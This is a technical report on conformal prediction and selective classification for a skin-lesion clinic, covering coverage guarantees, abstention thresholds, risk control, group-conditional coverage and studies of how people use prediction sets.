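Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made full conformal prediction much faster. They left a large pretrained model of images and text unchanged and refitted only a simple classifier on top of it, using a formula that updates the fit for one added case. They also used a fast conformal predictor to rule out implausible labels first. If this first stage excludes the right label at most 0.5% of the time and the full stage at most 9.5%, the two together exclude it at most 10% of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, conventional refitting would take about 500 seconds per image. The update formula reduced this to about a third of a second, and ruling out labels first reduced it to about 0.03 seconds.

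The full method's benefit was modest. The comparison covered 11 image collections, with a 90% target and an average of 16 labelled images per class. Coverage was at least 89.5% in 82% of calibrations with the full method, against 77% with a split method that used half the labels for fitting and half for calibration. Some of that difference comes from adding the two error rates, which is cautious. The full method gave a single label more often (68% of images against 64%), but its average set was slightly larger. The coverage proof does not apply to the fast formula, which only approximates a full refit, although Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found negligible differences from exact versions.

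With only four labelled images per class, the average coverage of full conformal prediction fell slightly below the target, even though one would expect the method to be most attractive when labels are scarcest. The clinic has 1,000 spare cases and a finished network, so split conformal prediction seems the better choice.

### Coverage with one calibration set

The proof averages over calibration sets, but the clinic has only one. Vladimir Vovk, one of the founders of conformal prediction, worked out how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Replace each calibration score by the share of all future patients whose scores would be lower. If the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share at the threshold is the coverage, so coverage behaves like the *k*-th smallest of *n* such numbers, which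 follows a Beta distribution:

$$P_{X,Y}\{Y \in \Gamma(X) \mid D\} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

For the clinic's 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. It averages 90.0%, and in 95% of calibrations it lies between about 88.1% and 91.8%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. The clinic still has a 48% chance of getting coverage below 90%.

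To promise 90% for the calibration set actually used, the engineer chooses a stricter rank. The *k*-th smallest of *n* random numbers is at least *p* exactly when fewer than *k* of them fall below *p*, so

$$P_D\{\text{coverage} \ge p\} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

This is the same kind of binomial sum as in the Clopper-Pearson bound. With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.9, it equals 93.9% for rank 915 and 95.1% for rank 916. The engineer therefore uses the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. Average coverage rises to 91.5%, and the sets grow a little.

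Researchers call sets with such a guarantee PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction sets. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence in the calibration set, and "approximately correct" to the 10% of patients whose sets may still miss the right answer. The table shows the results of the two formulas for calibration sets of different sizes.

| Calibration cases | Rank for 90% coverage on average | Chance that coverage is below 85% at that rank | Rank for 90% coverage with 95% confidence |
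|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19.7% | None |
| 50 | 46 | 11.2% | 49 |
| 100 | 91 | 5.5% | 96 |
| 200 | 181 | 1.5% | 188 |
| 1,000 | 901 | Below 0.001% | 916 |

The 19.7% in the first row is close to the 19% that Kladny and colleagues observed on colon tissue. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so the probability is 0.85¹⁰. They no longer saw the shortfall at 200 cases, but the formula still puts its probability at about 1 in 70 calibrations.

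With fewer than 29 calibration cases, no choice of rank can guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because even using the largest score as the threshold gives less than 90% coverage more than 5% of the time. A hospital with 20 confirmed cases of a disease can still get the marginal guarantee, but that does not ensure 90% coverage for its own patients.

The formula also assumes that the engineer chose the target before looking at the calibration data. In the example, the engineer raised the target from 90% to 99% after counting the classifier's errors on the same photographs. With two possible targets, each guarantee needs 97.5% confidence for both to hold together with 95% confidence. For 99% coverage, the engineer must therefore use the 997th smallest score instead of the 996th.

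### Prediction sets for radiation doses

In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) tried the method on a harder output than a diagnosis. Their model predicts a suitable radiation dose at every point of a three-dimensional scan, for use in planning radiotherapy. It was built for head-and-neck cancer and had an average error of 2.5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose). They repeatedly divided 100 held-out patients at random into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing.

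Each scan consists of a huge number of small cubes called voxels. Voxels from the same patient are related, like several photographs of one lesion, so exchangeability is plausible for patients but not for voxels. The researchers therefore gave each patient a single score instead of pooling the voxels into millions of calibration cases.

The choice of score determined what the guarantee meant. One version used the largest error anywhere in the patient's body. The intervals then contain the true dose at every voxel for at least 90% of patients. A single bad voxel can widen the intervals everywhere, and typical widths were 44 to 56 Gy on a scale that ended at 80. A second version used the error that 90% of the patient's voxels do not exceed. For at least 90% of patients, the intervals then contain the true dose at 90% or more of the voxels. Typical widths fell to about 18 Gy.

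Calibrating the tumour region separately reduced the typical interval width there further, to 8.6 Gy. Dividing each error by the disagreement within an ensemble of 16 models had the same effect in that region and also narrowed the intervals elsewhere. The coverage guarantee still comes from conformal calibration, and the ensemble only adjusts the interval widths.

Coverage averaged about 90% in all versions and typically varied by about 5 percentage points between random divisions, close to what the Beta distribution implies for 50 calibration and 50 test patients. However, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may be too wide to be useful in the clinic, partly because one patient can have several acceptable plans. For example, one plan may spare the left salivary gland and another the right. An interval that allows for both plans has to run from a low to a high dose at each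 gland, so the prediction set also includes a plan that damages both. This is an example of Gap 6 on the National Academies' list.

### What people do with prediction sets

A person usually has to turn the set into one decision, and the coverage proof does not extend to that step. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, studied this step in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the types of names in sentences. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as those three labels.

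Participants given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three labels in all three tasks (59.1% against 55.4% in the emotion task). The advantage was largest when the set held only one label. The sets did not consistently make people faster. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the participants (67% in the emotion task), so a firm that cared only about average accuracy would have done better using the model alone in those tasks.

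*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results. In the study, 600 people labeled photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. On easy images, showing people conformal sets worked no better than showing them the model's top answer or its top ten, and sometimes worked worse. On hard but undistorted images, participants were right 74% of the time when the sets were relatively small and 53% when they were large, though the images with large sets were probably harder.

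Sets helped most on some hard images that the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost. On those images whose sets averaged 30 labels, participants got 45% right with the sets, 36% with the top ten answers, 17% with the top answer and 24% without help. On those whose sets averaged 91 labels, participants did about as well without help.

The two trials tested somewhat different things. Zhang and colleagues showed softmax scores alongside the top answers, while Cresswell and colleagues withheld them from all participants. On easy images, the softmax scores were fairly reliable and may have been more informative than the length of a set. The number of labels also matters, since reading 30 suggestions differs from choosing between two. With five diagnoses, the clinic is closer to the trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

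Designers also have to decide whether users may choose an answer outside the prediction set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 participants sorted images into 16 categories. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also choose outside it. The classifier was more accurate than participants working alone (84.8% compared with 76%), which helps explain the result.

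However, if people must choose from the set and the right label is missing, someone who would have found it alone will be wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) showed how to keep such harm below a chosen frequency, and found that doing so trades off against accuracy. Narrowing people's options can also help in a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe a wildfire game with 1,600 participants. People whose possible actions were narrowed by an AI agent did about 30% better than people playing alone, and slightly better than the agent itself.

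None of these experiments tested doctors on their own work. A dermatologist may know things that aren't in the classifier's input, such as how the lesion has changed since last year, so it would be risky to use this evidence to forbid diagnoses outside the set.

Medical studies without such trials show how the sets might be useful. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, a 2026 evaluation of cancer classifiers, the prediction set contained the right label in 79.7% of misclassified cases. Much of this follows from the coverage rate. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and its sets include its top answer and reach 90% coverage, the sets must contain the right label for three quarters of its errors. Individual sets are more informative. One breast cancer patient's set held three labels that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which suggested a further laboratory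 test. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with labels from several experts. The sets reliably covered the true class but often included unlikely classes.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to say how a doctor should use a prediction set. With a calibrated probability of melanoma, the doctor can weigh the risk of missing a cancer against that of an unnecessary biopsy. A prediction set lists the possible diagnoses without their probabilities. If the cut-off is a softmax score of 8%, the set of melanoma, benign mole and seborrhoeic keratosis is the same whether melanoma scores 46% or 9%. The set is enough for a doctor who always acts on the worst diagnosis listed, but a doctor who wants to limit biopsies also needs to know how likely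 melanoma is.

Hullman and colleagues also warn against applying the coverage rate to an individual patient, a mistake they find in applied papers that call conformal sets "personalized". The clinic's 99% is an average over all its patients. Coverage may be above 99% for patients with one-diagnosis sets and well below it for patients with three-diagnosis sets.

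## Deciding when the system answers and when it refers a case

If every patient gets a prediction set, a dermatologist still has to look at every case. The clinic's manager would rather let the classifier settle the clear cases alone and send only the doubtful ones to the dermatologist. The usual method is to set a threshold on a confidence score, such as the top softmax score. The classifier answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise.

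A higher threshold usually lowers the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases, but the system also answers fewer cases. Papers in this area call the share of cases answered "coverage". This report uses "answer rate" instead, because "coverage" has a different meaning for prediction sets.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best possible trade-off between errors and referrals when the true probabilities are known. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces selective classification back to Chow's work. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs $c_w$ and a referral costs $c_r$. If the top diagnosis is right with probability *p*, answering costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. The classifier should therefore answer when

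$$p \ge 1-\frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral, the classifier should answer only when its top diagnosis is at least 95% likely to be right.

The clinic can't apply this rule directly because its softmax scores are not calibrated probabilities and the harm of a missed melanoma is hard to quantify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe the same difficulty in quantifying harm for self-driving cars, where someone would have to decide how bad it is for the autopilot to disengage. They instead ask the user to set the highest acceptable selective risk. Their method also works with uncalibrated scores, as long as the scores rank cases by how reliable the answers are.

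### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, takes *m* labelled cases, a target selective risk and a tolerated probability δ that the guarantee fails.

1. Sort the cases by confidence score.
2. Take the middle score as the threshold. Count the cases at or above it and the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate from these two counts, with δ/⌈log₂ *m*⌉ in place of δ.
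4. If the bound is below the target, try a threshold halfway down the remaining range, so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise try one halfway up.
5. After ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by the number of rounds is a Bonferroni correction, which is also used to account for picking the best of many models. With 1,000 cases there are ten rounds, so a total risk of 5% leaves 0.5% for each bound.

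Suppose that with a threshold of 85%, the system answers 600 of the clinic's 1,000 calibration cases and gets 6 wrong. If the engineer fixed that threshold beforehand, the 95% bound on the selective risk is about 2.0%, or 1,200 wrong answers among 60,000 a year. If the engineer picked it as the best of ten thresholds, the bound rises to about 2.6%, or 1,550 wrong answers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed, but every threshold after the first depends on the errors counted so far. An engineer can avoid this problem by listing the thresholds beforehand, say 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%, and correcting for all ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves the guarantee for such a list. However, the paper's algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and makes no correction,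 which the theorem doesn't cover.

Another option is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and compute a single bound on the rest. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares this approach with the Bonferroni correction. If the clinic kept 500 cases for computing the bound and the classifier answered 300 of them with 3 errors, the bound would be about 2.6%, so splitting gains nothing over correcting for ten thresholds. With 100 candidate thresholds, the corrected bound would be about 3.1%, so splitting would give the tighter bound.

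The best-known result from 2017 is for ImageNet, a collection of images showing 1,000 kinds of object. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled images to set the threshold at which the ResNet-50 network would answer. They guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the right label would be missing from the network's top five for at most 2% of the images it answered. The network answered 59% of the test images. When only the top label counted, it answered 26% with a 2% error limit, 49% with a 5% limit and 65% with a 10% limit.

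Networks have improved a lot since then, but the procedure is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. Geifman and El-Yaniv later designed SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to abstain. More recent methods also extend the guarantee. For example, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* bounds the system's answer rate and usefulness together with its error rate.

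### Missed tumours and other losses

The manager may worry more about melanomas that the classifier labels as something else without a doctor seeing them than about errors in general. The engineer can give each patient a loss of 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise, so a referred melanoma has a loss of 0. Raising the threshold can't increase the average loss over all patients, because it never turns a referral into an answer. It can increase selective risk, though, because it may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

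Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, developed a method for losses that never rise as the output becomes more cautious. Their outputs are prediction sets, and a larger set is more cautious. A referral fits the scheme if it counts as a set of all five diagnoses. The method also assumes independent draws and a setting cautious enough to have zero risk. Let λ be the setting, with larger values more cautious. For each λ the engineer computes an upper bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ that holds with probability 1 − δ for that setting alone, and then picks

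$$\hat\lambda = \inf\{\lambda : \hat R^+(\lambda') < \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \ge \lambda\}$$

The true risk at this setting is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. No Bonferroni correction is needed. To see why, let λ* be the setting at which the true risk equals α. The engineer can end up with a riskier setting only if the bound at λ* is below the true risk there, which happens with probability at most δ however many settings the engineer tried.

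Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, needs only exchangeability. For a loss of at most *B*, the engineer chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the *n* calibration cases. The new patient's expected loss is then at most α, provided the most cautious setting never has a loss above α.

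The proof starts with a hypothetical engineer who also knows the new patient's loss and picks the least cautious setting at which all *n* + 1 losses average at most α. By exchangeability, the new patient's expected loss at that setting is at most α. The actual rule substitutes the worst possible loss, *B*, for the new patient's loss, so its setting is at least as cautious and the expected loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 when a set omits the right answer and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

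Conformal risk control bounds the average risk over possible calibration sets, while risk-controlling prediction sets bound the risk with high confidence for the one calibration set in use. Suppose the manager will accept missed melanomas in 0.2% of patients. Conformal risk control allows one miss among the 1,000 calibration cases, because (1 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.2%. With the same single miss, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.47%, or about 470 patients a year instead of 200. Guaranteeing 0.2% at that confidence would take about 1,500 calibration cases without a miss.

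A loss can also reflect how serious an error is. Bates and colleagues give the example of brain scans, where missing a stroke might count 1,000 times as much as failing to list "normal". Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of polyps (growths in the gut), where the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed. They used 1,000 calibration images and a target average loss of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

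### Learn then Test

Selective risk can rise as the system becomes more cautious, so controlling it requires a method that allows for this. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) choose settings by hypothesis testing. For each setting on a list, the engineer tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the risk were exactly at the target, and the engineer certifies the setting if this probability is small enough.

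With a Bonferroni correction for ten thresholds, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.5%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The engineer orders the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, compares each p-value with the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The table shows four of the clinic's thresholds, tested against a target of 2%.

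| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 350 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 480 | 3 | 1.3% |
| 85% | 600 | 6 | 4.4% |
| 80% | 680 | 11 | 29% |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies the 85% threshold, so the classifier can answer 600 of the 1,000 cases. The Bonferroni correction would certify none of the four thresholds. The engineer has to start the sequence with a threshold at which the classifier answers at least 149 calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold can't pass even if the classifier makes no errors, and the sequence ends at once.

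The observed error rate at the 80% threshold is 1.6%. A naive rule that only requires an observed rate under 2% would accept this threshold, although a classifier with a true error rate of 2% would do at least this well in 29% of samples. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that users may mistake the error budget of such a rule for a guarantee. It also lists conformal risk control among the high-confidence methods, but the original version of that method bounds only an average. Kladny and colleagues criticise average guarantees in medicine, but note that their criticism doesn't generally apply to Learn then Test or risk-controlling prediction sets.

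Learn then Test can also handle several requirements at once. If the clinic sets one limit on selective risk and another on missed melanomas, the engineer uses the larger of the two p-values at each threshold.

Conformal risk control can fail badly on selective risk because the loss may rise as the system becomes more cautious. The expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This is very conservative unless the loss almost never rises with caution.

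*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds a correction for how much the result depends on any single calibration case. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy on the answered images from just below 90% to just above it, while Learn then Test was much more cautious. However, the correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof for that step to future work.

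### Selecting cases from a batch

Sometimes the clinic has a batch of photographs and wants to pick out the lesions that are safe to leave alone. Selecting every patient whose prediction set lists only harmless diagnoses can lead to many errors, because coverage is an average over all patients and the errors can be concentrated among those selected. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example using a collection of molecules, 3% of which were active against an HIV target. Among the molecules whose prediction set contained only "active", about 80% were inactive when the sets had 90% coverage, and more than 35% were inactive even with 99% coverage.

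Conformal selection bounds the expected share of wrong cases among those selected. At the clinic, the wrong cases are cancers selected as harmless. To compute a conformal p-value for each new photograph, the engineer counts the cancers in the calibration data that the model rated at least as harmless as the new lesion, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. The chance that a new lesion is a cancer and has a p-value of at most *t* is no more than *t*.

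The engineer then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. With *m* photographs and a tolerated share *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* p-values are at most *qk*/*m*, and selects the cases with those p-values. Suppose the batch has 500 photographs, *q* is 1%, and 300 of the p-values are at most 0.6%. Since 1% × 300/500 = 0.6%, the clinic can select all 300. On average, at most 0.6% of the 500 patients, or three, have cancer and a p-value this low, and three is 1% of the 300 selected.

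Like the guarantee from conformal risk control, this one holds on average, so a particular batch can contain more cancers than the limit allows. The limit applies to the selected group as a whole, which suits a clinic that wants to filter out low-risk patients, a use that Jin and Candès also suggest.

Selection also causes problems for prediction sets. If the clinic shows sets only for the cases it does not refer, those cases may no longer be exchangeable with the full calibration data. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves that the selected calibration and new cases remain exchangeable with each other if the selection rule treats both alike.

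### When the score ranks errors badly

All these methods can meet their target by answering almost nothing. If the clinic's confidence score were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would be about 5% at every threshold. No threshold would then meet a 2% target, so the dermatologists would get all 100,000 patients. If the score instead ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the classifier could answer 950 of the 1,000 calibration cases without an error.

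Rabanser's doctoral thesis on abstention, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), splits the gap between real and perfect scores into five sources of error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which shares its title with a chapter of the thesis, defines four of them: label noise, a classifier that falls short of the best possible one, a score that ranks cases in the wrong order, and limited sample size.

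Better calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking. If the engineer lowers every score of 95% to 85% and every score of 90% to 75%, the scores may be closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, but the order of the patients stays the same. The classifier would then answer the same 600 cases and make the same 6 errors.

Using a different score can greatly reduce the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top softmax score with a method that runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. At a 60% answer rate on ImageNet, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other method. Rabanser's method combines predictions from versions of the network saved during training. It matched or beat earlier methods at selective prediction, without the need to train a full ensemble.

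### Who gets referred

A single threshold can affect groups of patients very differently. Suppose the 600 answered cases consist of 420 of the 500 dermatoscope images, with 2 errors, and 180 of the 500 phone images, with 4 errors. The clinic then refers 16% of the dermatoscope patients and 64% of the phone patients, so the phone patients wait for a doctor four times as often. Their answers are also less reliable. The 95% bound on the error rate is about 5.0% for the phone answers alone, compared with 2.0% for all answers.

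The imbalance can also be deliberate. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can deny service to chosen people by making a model look uncertain about them, while keeping the model's accuracy high. The proposed defence combines an audit of the model's calibration with a cryptographic proof that the operator is using the audited model. The audit can work only if its test data include enough of the people affected.

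### Whether the staff can take the referrals

The guarantee covers the 60,000 answered cases but not the 40,000 referrals. In the calibration data, the classifier got 44 of the 400 referred cases wrong, or 11%. Referral reduces errors only if the dermatologists have a lower error rate on the same hard cases. Even if they got only 5% of the referrals wrong, they would make 2,000 wrong diagnoses a year, more than the 1,200 allowed among the classifier's answers.

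The threshold also has to suit the number of patients the dermatologists can see. If each can see 5,500 referred patients a year, 40,000 referrals require more than seven dermatologists. A clinic with four can take 22,000, so the classifier has to answer 78% of cases. The engineer can do this by setting the threshold at the 780th highest calibration score. If there are 18 errors among those 780 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3.4%. The bound needs no correction for choosing the threshold, because the engineer used only the scores to choose it, not the diagnoses.

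The manager may prefer to see several combinations of staffing and error rate before deciding. Ten Bonferroni-corrected bounds allow this because they all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives bounds that hold over a whole range of settings, for losses that never increase as the system becomes more cautious. These bounds are looser, and uniform bounds of this general kind performed poorly in the *Learn then Test* experiments.

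The number of referrals can change after release even if the threshold does not. If phone images grow from half to 80% of the total, and the classifier answers each type as often as before, the answer rate falls from 60% to about 46%, and referrals rise from 40,000 to about 54,000 a year. Once the dermatologists are fully booked, each extra referral also delays someone else, possibly a patient with melanoma. The penalty for a referral in Chow's rule then depends on the length of the queue, and a threshold that made sense at 40,000 referrals may be too strict at 54,000.

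## What can be promised for groups and single cases

Average coverage of 90% can hide a group of patients whose prediction sets are usually wrong. Suppose the clinic's sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 45% of the other tenth. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Of 100,000 patients a year, 10,000 get a set without the right diagnosis. The smaller group accounts for 5,500 of them, although it has only 10,000 patients.

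Miss rates can differ between groups. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) built prediction sets for classifying messages as email or spam, with a target miss rate of 5%. Over eight runs, the sets missed the right label for 3.6% of genuine email and 9.1% of spam.

Trying to make the sets small can even leave some cases without one. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input has no bearing on the answer, and both follow the same bell curve. Every case should then get the same interval. But the smallest region that covers 90% of all pairs of input and answer is a disc. Cases with inputs near the middle get intervals with about 97% coverage, while the 3% with the most extreme inputs get no interval.

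Conditional coverage would rule this out. In its strictest form, it requires

$$P\{Y \in \Gamma(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every single input *x*, whatever the distribution of the data.

### Why no useful method covers every single case

Vovk proved that this requirement forces useless answers, and Lei and Wasserman proved it without assuming any particular method. In Vovk's version for classification, the method must include each possible label in its prediction set with at least the target probability, 1 − α, for almost every input that never recurs exactly. With five possible diagnoses and a 90% target, the sets must contain at least 4.5 diagnoses on average. If the answer is a number, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

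The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the method leaves melanoma out of its set for a particular photograph more than 10% of the time. The second is the same except that all images in a tiny cluster around this photograph show melanomas. If one patient in a million falls into the cluster, 1,000 calibration photographs have only a 0.1% chance of including such a patient. The calibration data therefore almost always look the same in both worlds, and the method leaves out melanoma about as often in the second, where melanoma is the right answer. To be safe in every possible world, the method must include melanoma for this photograph at least 90% of the time, and the same goes for the other four diagnoses.

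Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage only in every group that makes up at least a given share of patients. A crude way to get this is to raise overall coverage. The clinic's 99% sets miss 1% of patients, so even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the patients, coverage there would still be 90%. Barber and colleagues proved that if the guarantee must hold for every group of at least that size, however odd, no method can give substantially shorter intervals on average than this crude one.

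A patient might be satisfied with coverage among similar patients, meaning those whose images lie within some distance of their own. This helps only if a few numbers describe each image. Barber and colleagues found that with *n* calibration cases and at least 2*n* + 1 numbers per image, the crude method is again essentially the best available for exchangeable data. With the clinic's 1,000 calibration cases, that threshold is 2,001 numbers, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000.

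Some engineers aim only to improve conditional coverage in practice. *CLEAR* widens each interval by a weighted sum of estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On 17 datasets, its intervals were on average 28% and 18% narrower than those of its two baselines. But its proof of conditional coverage applies only as the data grow without limit, and only if the underlying models converge on the truth.

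### A separate threshold for each group

A guarantee is possible for a few groups if the engineer names them in advance. If the groups do not overlap, the engineer can compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. In Vovk's experiment, this brought the miss rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam.

The groups can also be defined by the right answer. To guarantee coverage for melanomas, the engineer computes a threshold from the calibration melanomas alone and includes melanoma in a new patient's set if its score for that patient is at or below the threshold. Each other diagnosis is checked against its own threshold, so the engineer can build the set without knowing the patient's true diagnosis.

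Each group needs enough calibration cases to get a guarantee without the system listing every answer. The table shows the minimum number. The last column assumes that 3% of patients have melanoma.

| Coverage promised in the group | Cases needed, marginal guarantee | Cases needed, 95% confidence | Random patients to label for that many melanomas, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | About 970 |
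| 95% | 19 | 59 | About 2,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | About 10,000 |

The clinic's 30 melanomas are just enough to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence. To guarantee this for all five diagnoses together, the engineer divides the 5% risk by five and needs 44 cases of each. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the group's largest score, so a single unusual case can make many prediction sets larger. Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 cases.

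The melanoma threshold uses only melanomas, so the engineer can reach 299 by collecting extra ones from old records instead of labeling 10,000 random patients. This works only if the extra melanomas resemble those the clinic will see.

### Overlapping groups and changing mixes

Separate thresholds require many more cases when groups overlap. A patient photographed by phone may also be over 70 and have dark skin. Two camera types, four age bands and three skin tones make 24 combinations, so 100 cases for each would require at least 2,400 in total.

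*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids splitting the data this way. Each patient's threshold is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. The method fits the adjustments to the calibration scores and a trial score for the new patient, using the same kind of lopsided penalty as conformalized quantile regression (here nine to one). At the best fit, about 90% of the scores in each group are at or below their thresholds. Because the fit treats the new patient the same way as the calibration patients, the 90% applies to the new patient too.

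For a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of groups and any group *G* in it, the method guarantees

$$1-\alpha \le P\{Y \in \Gamma(X) \mid X \in G\} \le 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}$$

The lower limit on coverage always holds for independent draws, while the upper limit also requires that no scores tie. The gap between the limits widens as groups are added. With 1,000 calibration cases and five groups, coverage in a group that contains a tenth of the patients is between 90% and 95%. With 20 groups, it could be almost 100%, so the prediction sets might include nearly every possible answer. Bringing the upper limit back to 95% would take 4,000 calibration cases.

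The method also protects against some changes in the mix of patients. If coverage holds separately for dermatoscope and phone images, it still holds when phone images grow from half to 80% of the total. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to smoother changes, such as a shift that gives patients more weight the older they are. In each case, the probability of each diagnosis for a given image must stay the same.

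This guarantee still averages over calibration sets. Multivalid methods instead aim for coverage in many overlapping groups with the calibration set actually used. A version by Jung and colleagues fits the same kind of regression but leaves out the new patient. According to Gibbs and colleagues, this version's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many cases. In their simulations, the version's coverage was noticeably too low when it had one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

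*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups defined by both image and diagnosis, such as melanomas photographed by phone. Its error bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of patients. With the clinic's 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 17 percentage points for a group with half the patients and more than 100 points for a group with 1.5% of them, which makes the bound useless for the smaller group.

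The same ideas apply to text. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses the regression method because a single threshold can give hard prompts too little coverage.

### Calibrated probabilities

A doctor deciding on a biopsy may want a probability of melanoma instead of a prediction set, but estimating one for a single image runs into the same difficulty. A probability is the average of an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several impossibility proofs for estimating such averages for individual inputs.

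Calibration is a weaker requirement because it groups together all patients who get the same stated probability. Let *f*(*X*) be that probability, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient has melanoma and 0 otherwise. The calibration error for a case is

$$\left|\,P(Y=1 \mid f(X)) - f(X)\,\right|$$

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, call a predictor approximately calibrated if its calibration error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. Expected calibration error, a more common measure, averages the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over all cases, so a large error in a small group may barely affect it.

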